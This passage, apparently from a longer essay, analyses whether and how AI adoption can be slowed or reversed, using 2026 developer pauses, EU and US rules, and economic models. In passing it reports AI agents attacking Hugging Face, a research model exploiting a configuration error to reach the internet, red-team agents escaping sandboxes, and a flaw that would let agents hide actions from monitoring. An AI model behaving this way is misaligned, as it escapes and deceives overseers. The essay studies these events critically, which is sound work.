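To find hidden faults, caseworkers could redo a random 50 of the office's 4,000 weekly claims. They would choose the claims after the system had decided them and reach their own answers before seeing the system's. This would take two or three caseworkers and cost about 100,000 euros a year. It would also deal with much of the problem of a system behaving well only when observed, because the system would have no information about which claims people would check.

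Suppose the system wrongly refuses one claim in every 100. The chance that a month's checks, about 200 claims, include at least one of these is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If the system wrongly refuses only one claim in 1,000, the chance of finding a wrong refusal falls to about 18% a month. Over a year it is about 93%, but by then the system will have wrongly refused around 200 families. These figures are optimistic, because a single wrong refusal looks like an ordinary mistake. The office would need to find several before it could see a pattern, and someone senior would have to be willing to look. Robodebt's managers continued the scheme despite having received a series of tribunal rulings.

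Checking 500 claims a week would find the rarer fault about ten times as fast, at ten times the cost. A cheaper improvement would be to publish the results and send them to an outside auditor, so that the managers who bought the system aren't the only people who see them. The office would have to accept some embarrassing headlines about errors it might otherwise have corrected quietly.

Random checks do little against a sudden failure. If the system wrongly stopped payments to every claimant one morning, the office would know by lunchtime, but some people would already have missed their rent. The office can limit that loss only by restricting the system beforehand, for example by requiring a person to approve the day's decisions whenever they would stop more than 50 payments. On an unusually busy day, that rule would also delay correct decisions.

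## Who can slow AI down, and does competition let them?

The person who discovers a fault in an AI system often can't stop it. At the hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker can report wrongful refusals, but only the managers can switch the system off, and only for their own office. The supplier could stop selling it anywhere in the country, and a government could order the supplier to do so. So far, those whose decisions would affect the most people have used their power the least.

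### Adopters and developers

An organisation rarely needs anyone's permission to stop using AI, although its contract may require it to keep paying. Klarna and Ford both changed course on their own authority, but their decisions applied only to themselves. A professional body's decision can apply more widely, as when the accountants' association ended most of its remote exams for trainees worldwide.

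A developer can stop training new models, hold back a finished one, or shut down a model that customers already use. Only a shutdown forces anyone to change how they work. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it removed GPT-4o from its app and replaced it with a newer model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety rules for its own models, once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to cut corners, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation.

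Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year. On 18 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) that OpenAI was using to prepare models for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

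OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October.

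OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed. This made the short pause worthwhile, but outsiders have less reason to be confident about OpenAI's security in general. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the safety of AI models. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

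On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's second delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

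Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt what it was selling.

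The 2026 pauses show that developers can stop training for a few weeks, even in a close race. They are very weak evidence about whether society could withdraw AI that people already rely on. The companies stopped work on future models but kept their existing products running, so no hospital or ministry had to manage without them. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude is much better evidence about withdrawal.

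### What "pacing the frontier" means

In September, before the delay, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their most advanced models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had come to this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable.

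He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

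Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is short by comparison, since Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one year.

An open letter also titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for international control over when developers build AI above a given level of ability. Its supporters distinguish this from a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Thezvi adds that most signatories would accept progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents have in mind. If so, a society could adopt everything the letter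 proposes and still see AI spread faster than its institutions can adjust.

Amodei now wants legislation because one company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, but it exempts safety research and decides which research qualifies. Hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

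Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that these companies should have so much say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that other critics fear a slowdown would strengthen the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. Amodei would apply his rules only to the most advanced developers, which would spare small firms at first but restrict a challenger just as it began to threaten the leaders. Legislators could reduce this problem by having an independent agency set the thresholds, which Amodei also suggests.

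### What governments can order

The European Union has some of the most explicit legal powers to stop an AI system. Its AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk, including systems that help decide who gets a benefit or a job, and AI in products such as medical devices. If a supplier has reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the Act, *Article 20* (European Commission) requires the supplier to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform the distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it.

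Under the Act, "withdrawing" a system means only that it is no longer supplied to new customers. A recall means getting it back from existing customers or putting it out of use. Of the two, only a recall would require the benefits office to change anything. The office would separately have to suspend the system if it had reason to think that normal use endangered people's health, safety or rights.

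None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A benefits office that adopts AI in early 2027 could therefore dismiss most of its caseworkers before its supplier has any duty under the Act to recall a faulty system.

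The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it may then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

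There seems to be no public case of the Commission restricting a model in this way. A full recall would be drastic because thousands of firms may have built services on the model, and many would have no replacement ready. The Commission would probably hesitate for that reason, and for longer if more firms had adopted the model. Restricting new sales would be much less disruptive but would leave existing systems running.

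In spring 2023, Italy showed that a government can temporarily remove a popular AI product. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it changed its privacy controls. This was an easy case, since ChatGPT was only four months old and few organisations depended on it.

The US government has mostly relied on companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. The accord also calls for an independent auditor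 or evaluator to assess the controls and an independent board committee to oversee everything.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the signatories agreed to meet and develop common standards, but that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor.

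If experts working for the Commission find a dangerous model, the Commission can demand a recall and fine the developer for refusing. An auditor who finds the same model under the American accord reports to the company's board, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to make the board act. But the accord covers several of the world's leading developers, who could start on its commitments at once, while Europe's rules for high-risk systems are still a year or more away. The signatories also accept that turning the commitments into law may make sense, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

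Other American plans go further. In August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

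### Why both sides may adopt when both would rather wait

Competition can push organisations to adopt AI before any of them thinks it wise. For example, two insurers might each be deciding whether to hand their claims to a new AI system now or test it for another year. If both wait, each earns 6 million euros. An insurer that adopts early can cut its prices and take business worth 5 million from a rival that waits, but it expects to lose 3 million to faults that more testing would have caught. If both adopt early, neither takes business from the other, and each still expects to lose 3 million to faults.

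The table shows their profits in millions of euros, with the first insurer's profit given first.

| | Second insurer waits | Second insurer adopts now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First insurer waits** | 6 and 6 | 1 and 8 |
| **First insurer adopts now** | 8 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

If its rival waits, the first insurer earns 8 by adopting and 6 by waiting. If its rival adopts, it earns 3 by adopting and 1 by waiting. It therefore adopts in either case, and the second insurer faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each insurer earns 3 although each would have earned 6 if both had waited.

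Let *g* be the business that an early adopter can take from its rival, and *h* the cost to it of adopting too soon. Whatever the rival does, adopting pays when *g* is greater than *h*. Both insurers would nevertheless do better to wait together whenever *h* is above zero. They are therefore trapped when:

0 < h < g

If the faults cost an early adopter 6 million instead of 3 million, each insurer would wait even without a rule or agreement. Competition is dangerous mainly when others bear much of the harm from early adoption.

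A mere promise to wait doesn't help, because either insurer could gain 2 million by breaking it. Verification might. Suppose an inspector visits both firms, and each can adopt at once if the inspector catches the other cheating. A cheat earns 8 if the inspector misses the breach and 3 if the inspector catches it early. If the chance of early detection is *q*, the cheat can expect:

8(1 − q) + 3q = 8 − 5q

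This is less than 6 once *q* is above 0.4, so the inspector has to catch more than 40% of breaches early. But even a perfect inspector can't get an insurer to wait if it expects its rival to adopt, because it would earn 3 by adopting and only 1 by waiting, so the two firms have to agree to wait first.

Liability can slow adoption without an agreement between insurers. Suppose early adoption also costs policyholders 4 million in wrongly refused claims, and courts make the insurer repay them. Adopting early then costs the insurer 7 million and brings in at most 5 million, so each insurer waits whatever the other does. But if policyholders recover only a quarter of their losses, the insurer's cost falls to 4 million and both insurers adopt early again. The subpostmasters took about two decades to get a court to accept that Horizon was at fault, so people who have to prove a computer's error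 may recover even less than a quarter. Liability also does little to deter a company from risking a disaster far larger than it could pay for.

Among AI developers, the embedded evaluators would do the inspector's job. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in the civil courts under any new law, so his proposals combine both remedies. It is less clear how strongly the developers feel the pressure shown in the table. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, yet its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. That is weak evidence that restraint does not hurt a developer, because investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

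Amodei believes that competition can also favour safety. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as for safer AI. He thinks this is not worthwhile unless the safety standard at the top is good enough.

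### Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

Some people oppose slowing down because they fear that a hostile country would gain a decisive military or economic advantage. The Associated Press reported that Trump, who has promoted American leadership in AI, vowed in September never to "stifle" it. Amodei wants to slow down, but he calls a complete stop undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

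He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and a year's pause would use up all of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That seems likely while those companies are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up.

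Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead would allow. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan answers the fear of falling behind better than a call for an unconditional stop. However, the pause would use up America's lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, and a year of talks might use up all of it.

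The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which limits neither of them. The European Union is a better example of states slowing AI together. Its 27 members have banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and will follow the same rules for high-risk systems. As with DORA's exit plans, no EU firm will gain an advantage over another from weaker rules, but a French insurer could still lose business to non-EU competitors in markets where European law doesn't apply.

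Fear of losing the lead is mostly a reason to keep developing AI, and a much weaker reason to adopt it everywhere. If a benefits office keeps its caseworkers, China's models don't get any better. But adoption brings in some of the money that pays for training, so a country that used very little AI might eventually find AI harder to build. An army also has to consider what its enemies are adopting.

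## When does reversibility favour adopting early, and when does it favour waiting?

A government with full power over AI would still have to decide how soon to let people use it. Economists analyse such decisions using option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Reversibility usually strengthens the case for adopting early, but how much depends on how people would find out that the technology is harmful. If research or the passage of time would reveal the harm, they can learn about it without taking the risk, but they learn nothing by waiting if only use would reveal it.

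### Why it pays to keep a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who leaves a valley wild this year can still build there next year, but nobody can turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. If people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should count this loss against building, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

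Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a simple business example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). An investor can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. The widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and will then stay the same. At an interest rate of 10%, the investor's choices are worth:

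- Build now: −1,600 + 2,200 = $600
- Wait a year and build only if the price rises: 0.5 × (−1,600/1.1 + 3,000) ≈ $773

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $173 more because the investor never gets stuck with a factory that makes $100 widgets.

Suppose the investor could sell the factory next year for the full $1,600. Building now would then be worth about $827, more than waiting would be, because the investor would collect this year's $200 and could still sell the factory if the price fell. This is the basic case for adopting a reversible technology early.

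The investor, though, learns next year's price whether or not the factory is built, whereas a benefits office may not learn how an AI system treats claimants until the system has decided some claims.

### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a technology whose harms can be discovered only through use. A single planner decides for society over two periods. In the first, the planner chooses a level of adoption *x*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

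Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If the AI is harmful, each unit also does damage *d* > *b*. The planner initially puts the probability of harm at *μ* and multiplies second-period results by a discount factor *δ*. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals *x*, the share adopted in the first period. Adopting at 10% would therefore reveal a harmful system one time in ten, and full adoption would always show whether the AI is harmful.

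If the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the chance of harm is 30%, full adoption gains an average of 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 per period, so AI is barely worth having. With a discount factor of 0.9, adopting fully in both periods would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the planner could never learn anything.

If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully at once. There is a 70% chance that the AI proves safe and brings in 1 in the second period, and a 30% chance that the planner withdraws it and gets nothing:

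0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.73

Even a fairly pessimistic planner should adopt a reversible technology in order to learn. Full adoption is worthwhile as long as:

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/3.9 ≈ 49%

Without learning, the planner would adopt only if the chance of harm were below a third. When that chance is between 33% and 49%, adoption loses on average in the first period, but the planner still adopts to gain information.

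If adoption is irreversible, a planner who discovers harm cannot go below the first-period level *x*, and so loses 2*x* in the second period. The value of starting at *x* is:

V(x) = 0.1x + 0.9 × [0.7 − 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x²] = 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x²

Inside the square brackets, 0.7 is the expected gain from a safe system. The next term is the expected loss from a harmful system that the planner fails to notice and so extends to everyone. The last term is the expected loss from a harmful system that the planner discovers but can't remove. The best starting level is 0.64/1.08, or about 59%, which is worth about 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption.

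Some irreversible adoption can be worthwhile even if the planner expects it to do slightly more harm than good. At a 35% chance of harm, the best initial level of adoption is about 46%, but the planner should never adopt if the chance of harm is above about 37.5%.

These figures use the objectives in Gans's proofs rather than the formulas printed in the 2024 draft, several of which don't match those objectives. The draft has a minus sign in the denominator of the reversible threshold, which would make adoption worthwhile even at a 90% chance of harm. Its irreversible formula would put the best start in this example at 77%. Correcting the formulas doesn't change his general conclusion that learning by doing usually favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. The published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025),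 reaches the same conclusion, and Economic Policy's own summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

### If adoption is only partly reversible

Most real adoption lies between these two cases. Let *η* be the probability that the planner cannot withdraw a harmful system. The last term in V(x) then becomes 0.54*η*x², and full adoption remains the best policy until *η* exceeds about 59%. Even when *η* is 50%, full adoption is worth 0.46. A moderate risk of irreversibility therefore does not justify waiting, at least when use is the only way to learn and somebody is certain to notice the harm.

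However, that calculation treats the chance of being stuck as fixed, when it usually rises as an organisation hands over more work and dismisses more staff. If that chance rises in proportion to adoption, from zero at no adoption to certainty at full adoption, the best initial level of adoption is about 63%, worth 0.36. The planner should hold back the last third or so because those final steps do the most to make adoption irreversible.

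The table compares these cases with two in which laboratory tests, rather than use, have a 50% chance of exposing a harmful system during the first period.

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be undone? | Best first-period adoption | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | Makes no difference | 100% | 0.19 |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 0.73 |
| Through use | 50% chance | 100% | 0.46 |
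| Through use | Less likely as adoption grows | 63% | 0.36 |
| Through use | No | 59% | 0.28 |
| Through tests | Yes | 100% | 0.46 |
| Through tests | No | 0% | 0.36 |

With tests and reversible adoption, the planner adopts if the AI seems worthwhile on average, because the planner learns nothing from early use and can still undo it. If adoption is irreversible, the planner should wait for the test results. In this example, waiting for tests is better than learning through irreversible use whenever the tests have more than about a 35% chance of exposing a harmful system. Better testing can therefore make waiting the better choice even where there was a good argument for adopting early.

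### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger of a new technology as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use it. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may eventually cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Until then, the planner can move sectors between the two technologies freely.

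For a sector that the new technology suits as well as the old one did, their condition for adoption is:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

- Q_N and Q_O are what the sector produces in a year with the new and the old technology.
- g_N and g_O are the yearly growth rates of the two technologies, and r is the rate at which society discounts the future.
- μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind.
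- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming at all.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of what the new technology produces.

A sector should adopt once the extra output it gains this year is larger than this year's expected loss from being trapped. That loss is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

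In their example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and society discounts the future at 4%. Both technologies start at the same quality. There is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring it into every sector. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

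Adoption should be slow at first and then accelerate. With 3.8% growth, the first sectors should adopt after about nine years, but only about 5% should have adopted by year 20 and half by year 48. The least dangerous sectors go first, and the others follow as years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

### Should faster progress mean slower adoption?

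Surprisingly, the better technology takes longer to spread in this example. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that damage grows with the technology's abilities. Also, a technology that grows almost as fast as society discounts the future is so valuable that delaying it a few years loses relatively little of its value. The result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress should speed up adoption.

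The surprising result also depends heavily on trapped sectors staying trapped forever. The discounted value of permanent damage is about 71 times its current yearly size if the technology grows by 2.6%, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. If trapped sectors could get out after 20 years, these multiples would fall to about 17 and 20, and the result would reverse. Every sector should then adopt by about year 25 at 2.6% growth, and by about year 15 at 3.8%.

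This change shows that the case for very slow adoption in this example comes from permanent harm. Adoption still isn't safe, because twenty years is a long time to be stuck with a harmful system. A school system that took 15 years to stop relying on chatbots would be in serious trouble, but not permanently, unlike a society that lost control of AI for good. People who want slow adoption across the whole economy therefore need to explain which harms would be permanent, and in which sectors.

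Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated firms will usually adopt too early, because they ignore some of the damage to others. The sectors where adoption would do the most damage may even go first. For example, AI disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Taxing each sector differently could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about the likely damage in each. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others choose when to adopt. This is probably more sensible than a general slowdown, because translators and software firms could benefit while courts and prisons wait.

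### A speed limit

In practice, people learn both by using AI and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Scaling up reveals information but risks permanent harm, while waiting reveals other information but delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success than society does.

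One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may scale up by each date. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a ministry might let an AI system decide up to 20% of benefit claims in its first year and 50% in its second, but freeze the limit at 20% if successful appeals rose sharply.

The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it made every decision itself, using only what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much keener on risk it is than society. If the firm knows nothing extra and scales up as fast as the cap allows, society gets the regulator's own plan. If the firm goes more slowly, it presumably has information that makes caution worthwhile, and society, being less keen on risk, would want to be cautious too.

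A tax on all use would lack this advantage because it could discourage a firm from going as far as the regulator thinks worthwhile. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show, under slightly narrower assumptions, that among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. That matters for AI because firms will lobby hard against any limit that officials have come to regret.

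The proof depends on the firm being the party keener to adopt, which is probably true of AI developers and many insurers. It fits less well for a hospital whose manager gets the blame when AI harms a patient but little credit when it saves one. Such a hospital may adopt too slowly, and a speed limit won't make it adopt faster. A speed limit is also less useful for a technology that people really can withdraw, because much of the limit's value comes from preventing permanent mistakes.

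### Can a small trial reveal enough?

Governments and firms often run a pilot to avoid choosing between adopting and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares the three options for a firm that expects AI to improve quickly. Deploying a system costs 2, which the firm can't get back. In one example, the technology is at level 1 today and will average 1.8 next period, but a system installed now would capture only 20% of the improvement because upgrading it means rebuilding it.

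Deploying now would then lose 0.098, while waiting is worth 0.014. A pilot is worth 0.117 after subtracting its cost of 0.12, because the firm learns how to use AI well. The pilot also lowers the minimum technology level at which the firm would deploy next period from 2.5 to about 1.7. If the firm instead builds a system that captures 80% of future improvements, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

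The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, but his main point is still useful. When an installed system would soon be out of date, rapid progress can be a reason to experiment now and commit later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can justify delay, but they are worried about damage to society rather than a firm wasting its money.

For the same reason, his pilot only partly addresses worries about trust. It teaches staff how to adopt AI rather than how to work without it. A pilot also keeps a choice open only if the firm might abandon the project afterwards. A benefits office that has already promised the finance ministry its wage savings is unlikely to abandon the project, whatever the pilot finds.

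A small trial can find some harms very efficiently. Suppose the benefits office lets its AI system decide 200 of the 4,000 weekly claims for six months, and ten caseworkers redo each of those 200. If the system wrongly refused one claim in 1,000, the 5,200 claims in the trial would almost certainly include at least one wrong refusal, and about five on average. The checking would cost about 200,000 euros in wages.

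Gans excludes this possibility by assuming that the chance of discovery is proportional to use. If a trial with 5% adoption instead had a 90% chance of exposing a harmful system, starting with it would be worth about 0.56 even if adoption were irreversible, twice the value of starting at 59%. Learning by doing would then favour a small, well-monitored start, and most of the argument for rapid adoption would disappear.

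Gans's argument therefore supports speed only if the harm shows up at small scale. A six-month trial in one office can reveal wrong refusals, but it would miss some of the most worrying effects of AI, such as what happens when a whole country stops training caseworkers, or when fraudsters learn how to fool a system that every office uses. Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that appear only once people change their behaviour, as they might with AI in schools or on social media, and small trials have much the same weakness. The harms that people can discover only through wide adoption are also likely to be among the hardest to undo, so fast adoption is a dangerous way to find them.

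Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, seems to accept much of this. He writes that the unintended consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, similarly propose that a regulator either release an AI system immediately or test it first and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone don't work as well, partly because regulators can't see how dangerous developers think their systems are.

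### What if nobody recognises the harm?

All these arguments for learning assume that somebody will recognise the harm once it happens. The Post Office took 19 years to admit the faults in its Horizon accounting software, although every branch was using it.

Reversibility is much less valuable when people are unlikely to notice harm. In the worked example, with a 30% chance of harm, reversible adoption is worth 0.73 if people are certain to notice a harmful system, but about 0.30 if they have a 20% chance of noticing. The planner should still adopt, because AI is slightly beneficial on average, but being able to switch it off adds little.

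For a more pessimistic planner, the decision can depend on how likely someone is to recognise harm. With a 45% chance of harm, adopting a reversible system in order to learn is worth about 0.15 if someone is certain to recognise the harm. If the chance of recognising it falls below about 82%, the planner should not adopt at all. "Let's try it and see" is therefore a good argument only for people who can reliably detect harm. Random checks and published error rates help them do so, and an office that cuts these to save money weakens its case for adopting early.

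### Is no news good news?

In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, the planner becomes more confident when no harm appears. This is reasonable if harm would probably have come to light, but the planner learns very little from seeing no harm if it would have stayed hidden.

Suppose a planner in Gans's irreversible case thinks there is a 36% chance of harm. The best initial level of adoption is about 44%. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the estimated chance of harm to 24% and extends AI to everyone. But if the chance of noticing harm was only a tenth of what the planner assumed, the estimate should have fallen only to 35%. Extending AI would then be a mistake, because in this example AI does more harm than good on average when the chance of harm is above a third.

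Some harms also take years to appear, however many people use a system. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in their model, where the results of brief wide use and of long but limited use, even together, may not reveal what long, wide use would. A country that used AI tutors in every school for a year, and a single school that used them for ten years, might both miss the effects of a whole generation growing up with them.

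AI also changes while people are learning about it. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the danger as one fixed fact that society gradually discovers, but developers release new models every few months. Ten years without harm from a system that drafts letters provide little evidence about the safety of a successor that can move money. The evidence is more useful if the new system has similar abilities and the same limits on what it can do, so a regulator could reasonably ask for new tests whenever either changes a lot.

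In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause in AI development was premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One attack doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have been wise, and Koh and Sanguanmoo were right that people had learned a great deal from three years of use. But that experience was mostly with less capable systems, so it offered limited reassurance about later agents.

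### Can anyone act on what they learn?

The planner in these models can set the level of adoption for a whole society, whereas real institutions divide that power among many people. In the partly reversible version of Gans's example, the chance of being stuck should therefore include the chance that a minister refuses to reverse adoption. Once the combined chance passes 59%, starting with full adoption is no longer best, even if engineers could quickly switch the system off.

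Each country's best choice also depends on what others do because, as Gans notes, one country can learn from another's adoption. A small country can learn mostly by waiting, since its own use would add little to what the rest of the world finds out. If others' experience has more than a 35% chance of exposing a harmful system, that country does better to wait than to adopt irreversibly by itself. Denmark, for example, could learn a lot by waiting while the United States adopts quickly. But if every country waited, nobody would learn anything from use. Countries could share the burden by trying AI in different sectors and publishing the results, including the bad ones.

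A planner who doubts that anyone will be able to withdraw AI can also reduce the damage beforehand. Gans suggests spending on social security for people who lose their jobs, on cybersecurity, and on a securely dated digital archive to prevent anyone from later using AI to fake historical records. If such measures reduced the damage in the worked example from 3 to 2, full adoption would become the best start even if it were irreversible, and its value would rise from 0.28 to 0.76, before subtracting the cost of the measures.

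Measures like these work for harms that leave a government able to respond. They help much less if AI removes that ability, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies or officials. Gans sets this danger aside because it isn't clear that learning can guide policy on it. His model would be a poor guide here, since people who discovered such a harm through use might no longer be able to respond. Adoption that carries this risk should count as irreversible, even if the software is easy to switch off. Economists' usual assumption that society is neutral about risk is also much harder to defend when the possible harm is that large, as Charles Jones has shown for technologies that might cause human extinction.

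## What does delay cost?

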